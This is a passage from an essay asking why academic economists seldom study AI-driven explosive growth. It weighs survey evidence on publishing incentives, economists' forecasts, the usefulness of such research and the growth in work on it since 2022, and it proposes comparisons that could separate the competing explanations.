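In the second survey, 80% said the chance of publishing in a high-level journal was centrally important when they chose a subject. Among those who did empirical work, 62% found it easier to publish well if they put clean causal evidence ahead of the importance of the question. Andre and Falk conclude that the profession may be stuck, with few economists producing a different kind of research because they expect colleagues to reject it, even though most would welcome it.

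Editors do not seem to be the obstacle, since 54% of editorial board members at the top 50 journals also wanted more important questions at the expense of clean causal evidence. Publishing delays don't explain the mismatch either, because published topics moved slightly further from economists' stated preferences between 2009 and 2019.

Economists can easily favour "important" research when a survey lets each of them decide what is important. Andre and Falk checked whether economists had considered the downsides, and large majorities still called the changes they proposed feasible and desirable. But neither survey asked about changes in the growth rate. When economists divided 100 points among 19 fields according to how much research each should get, the field that includes growth ranked 15th by how much they wanted to expand it.

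Some of the changes economists want could make research on explosive growth less common. A majority wanted more relevance to policy, and 61% preferred theory closer to observed facts over pure theory. A government can act on a study of research subsidies next year, and an economist can compare that study with data, but neither is possible with a model in which machines do all research. The wish for more disruptive work could make research on explosive growth more common, so it isn't clear what economists would study if they followed their stated preferences.

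*Economists, mobilize* (Becker, 2026) describes a similar gap between public and private views on AI. Becker, a former economist who works on AI at METR, knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree that AI could soon transform society. He wants them to say so publicly, so that others who agree will feel free to speak too. If Andre and Falk's finding also holds for AI, their speaking out might change opinion in the profession quickly. But Becker's account is based on conversations with people he knows, who are probably more interested in AI than most professors.

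### Do economists think a large change is unlikely?

An economist who sees almost no chance of a large change in growth has good reason to study something else. Forecasts give mixed evidence on whether economists hold this view. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. But their median forecast for growth after rapid progress is only about 3.5% a year.

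Becker quotes Tom Cunningham, a colleague and fellow economist, who sees a more than 10% chance that AI will surpass people at almost all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham concludes that economists should treat this possibility as urgently as they treated the Second World War or COVID. The surveyed economists seem to accept something close to his estimate, since they give a 14% chance to a scenario that also includes physical work and arrives sooner. They disagree about how much it would change the economy.

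Economists' lack of interest is consistent with those forecasts, in which even rapid AI progress changes growth only a little. But the 3.5% forecast may be low because so few economists have worked through the alternatives, in which case the neglect helped produce the forecast as well as resulting from it.

Some AI researchers think economists rarely study growth far outside the historical range because of how they learn to think about labour and capital. Economists expect a larger population to create new work as well as more workers, because extra people also buy things, start companies and have ideas. They expect machines to become cheaper as factories make more of them, and to raise the value of the work done by people who use them. AI that could do everything a person can could be made in factories like a machine, and could also start companies and find new kinds of work like a growing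 population. An economist who thinks of it only as another machine will expect people to move to other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

This may describe a habit of thought, but it isn't a gap in the theory. Hanson, Trammell and Korinek, and others have used standard economic tools to model machines that do everything workers do. Scepticism about very capable AI is also common in other academic fields, including computer science, so training in economics cannot be the only cause.

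Distance in time is not a convincing explanation either, since economists routinely estimate the effects of climate change in 2100, when its largest costs will come. They took up the subject partly because governments and international bodies asked for estimates and physical scientists broadly agreed that the planet was warming, whereas there is no comparable agreement about AI.

Noy and Noy report a surge of economic research on pandemics in 2020 and 2021, although tenure committees and the five journals had not changed their standards. This suggests that economists quickly take up a new subject when they believe it matters now. But Covid-19 also produced new data every day, and governments urgently wanted advice, so we can't tell how much of the surge came from that belief.

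### Is there anything useful to say?

Even an economist who takes explosive growth seriously may struggle to write a paper that contributes something new. If AI causes human extinction, there will be no economy to study. If growth rises by half a percentage point, existing research already covers it. If machines make almost everything abundant, economists have no data on such a world and may have little to add to informed speculation.

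*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024) gives several reasons to think that economics would still be useful in a world of abundance. Computers and robots might become cheaper relative to land, energy and raw materials, which would shift income to the owners of those scarce inputs. Countries could lose their main exports to automation, and no effective system exists for the winners in one country to compensate the losers in another. Governments would also need ways to support people whose wages had collapsed.

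Korinek recommends planning for several scenarios instead of relying on one forecast. For example, a government that depends on taxing wages could work out in advance how it would tax capital. It would need that plan if labour's share of income collapsed, and would lose little by having it if the share stayed the same. Economists can do this kind of research without knowing the probability of explosive growth.

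The best defence of the present norms is that economists can answer narrow questions. An economist who studies the effect of a training programme or a research subsidy can give an estimate with a margin of error, and others can check it. Noy and Noy acknowledge that economists' high standards make them less likely than other social scientists to mistake correlation for cause. Speculation about growth has a much worse record. The dates by which Hanson's growth modes should have ended have passed, world output is far below Roodman's curve, and Gordon's forecast for output per person has so far been too low. Cochrane adds that forecasters who relied on historical trends would have underestimated China's growth in the 25 years after 1990 and overestimated America's after 1999, when it grew by 2% a year for a decade.

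This record is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, including the forecast that growth will stay at 2%, but a weaker reason to avoid studying the subject. Jones's test of Romer's model, for example, was about long-run growth and was precise enough to reject an influential theory.

Narrow studies can also supply estimates that the large models lack. Bloom and colleagues' measurements of research productivity give modellers their main estimate of β. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers produced one of the few direct estimates of how well one task substitutes for another. Becker calls small studies of "yesterday's AI" a poor use of economists' time, and wants economists to study how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research and what governments should do about it. But much of the work he proposes is conventional empirical research, such as randomised trials of AI on real technical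 tasks and regular surveys of technical workers' productivity. These studies would meet the profession's standards for hard evidence and still improve estimates of whether growth could accelerate.

Economists also have to decide when to do the work. Korinek suggests postponing some projects until better AI tools are available. He also thinks economists may have only a handful of papers left before machines write better ones, which makes the choice of subject more important. Waiting for better tools would make research on growth easier, but advice on how to prepare for explosive growth is of little use after it has begun.

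### More research since 2022

Research has clearly increased since Noy and Noy wrote. In November 2024, Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. According to Korinek, it includes questions about growth, innovation, the distribution of income and power, geopolitics, information, safety and human wellbeing.

Korinek's own output gives a rough idea of the pace. His 2024 summary cites ten of his working papers for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists:

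| Year | Korinek's NBER papers in the summary |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 |

Two of the ten are about using AI as a research tool. This is only one economist's list, not a count for the profession, but Restrepo, Jones and Tonetti, Farboodi and colleagues, and Davidson and colleagues all published models of very advanced automation in 2025 or 2026. The NBER has also invited economists to write a volume on transformative AI, and Stanford has offered a summer course on the subject, mainly for graduate students.

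Official institutions have begun to mention extreme outcomes too. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart showing three paths for American living standards. In the first, growth is slightly faster than before. In the second, income rises explosively, and in the third, it falls to zero because humans go extinct. The chart is an illustration rather than a forecast, but a central bank would probably not have published it a decade earlier.

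The NBER circulates working papers without peer review, so an increase in their number means economists are more interested, but not necessarily that journals are accepting more of the work. Much of the work comes from outside universities. Becker names Cunningham, Besiroglu and Leopold Aschenbrenner as influential researchers on AI who left academic economics or might have entered it. Davidson's first report came from a grant-maker, GATE came from Epoch AI, and Anthropic's research institute published the scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. This suggests some economists want to study the subject but find that easier elsewhere. Higher pay at AI companies could also have attracted some of them.

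### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence so far doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Concern about methods and concern about careers are especially hard to separate, because the journals that make careers also enforce the methods. Better data could distinguish them:

| Possible reason for neglect | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Journal decisions on papers about large changes in growth | Standard theory does as well as on other subjects, but forecasts and scenarios do much worse |
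| Careers | The same economists before and after tenure | They take up the subject soon after their jobs are secure |
| Belief | Economists with different growth forecasts but similar jobs | Those who expect large changes study them more, even before tenure |
| Usefulness | Research before and after new data or a government request | Research rises although economists' forecasts do not change |

Journals already have the records needed for the first comparison, including the papers they rejected, and economists' published CVs would be enough for the second. The comparison of forecasts needs more care because studying explosive growth may lead people to expect it, so researchers would have to record economists' forecasts first and then track what they study in the following years.

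Anthropic and OpenAI could help with the last comparison by releasing detailed data on how AI affects their own research. If economists rushed to use it, a lack of data had probably kept them from studying the subject.

To test Andre and Falk's explanation more directly, researchers could tell a random half of a large group of economists how many of their colleagues want more important and more disruptive research, then track what both halves work on. If the informed half became more likely to study large changes in growth, mistaken beliefs about colleagues would be part of why economists rarely study them. If neither half changed what it worked on, economists' own doubts about the subject would be a more likely explanation.
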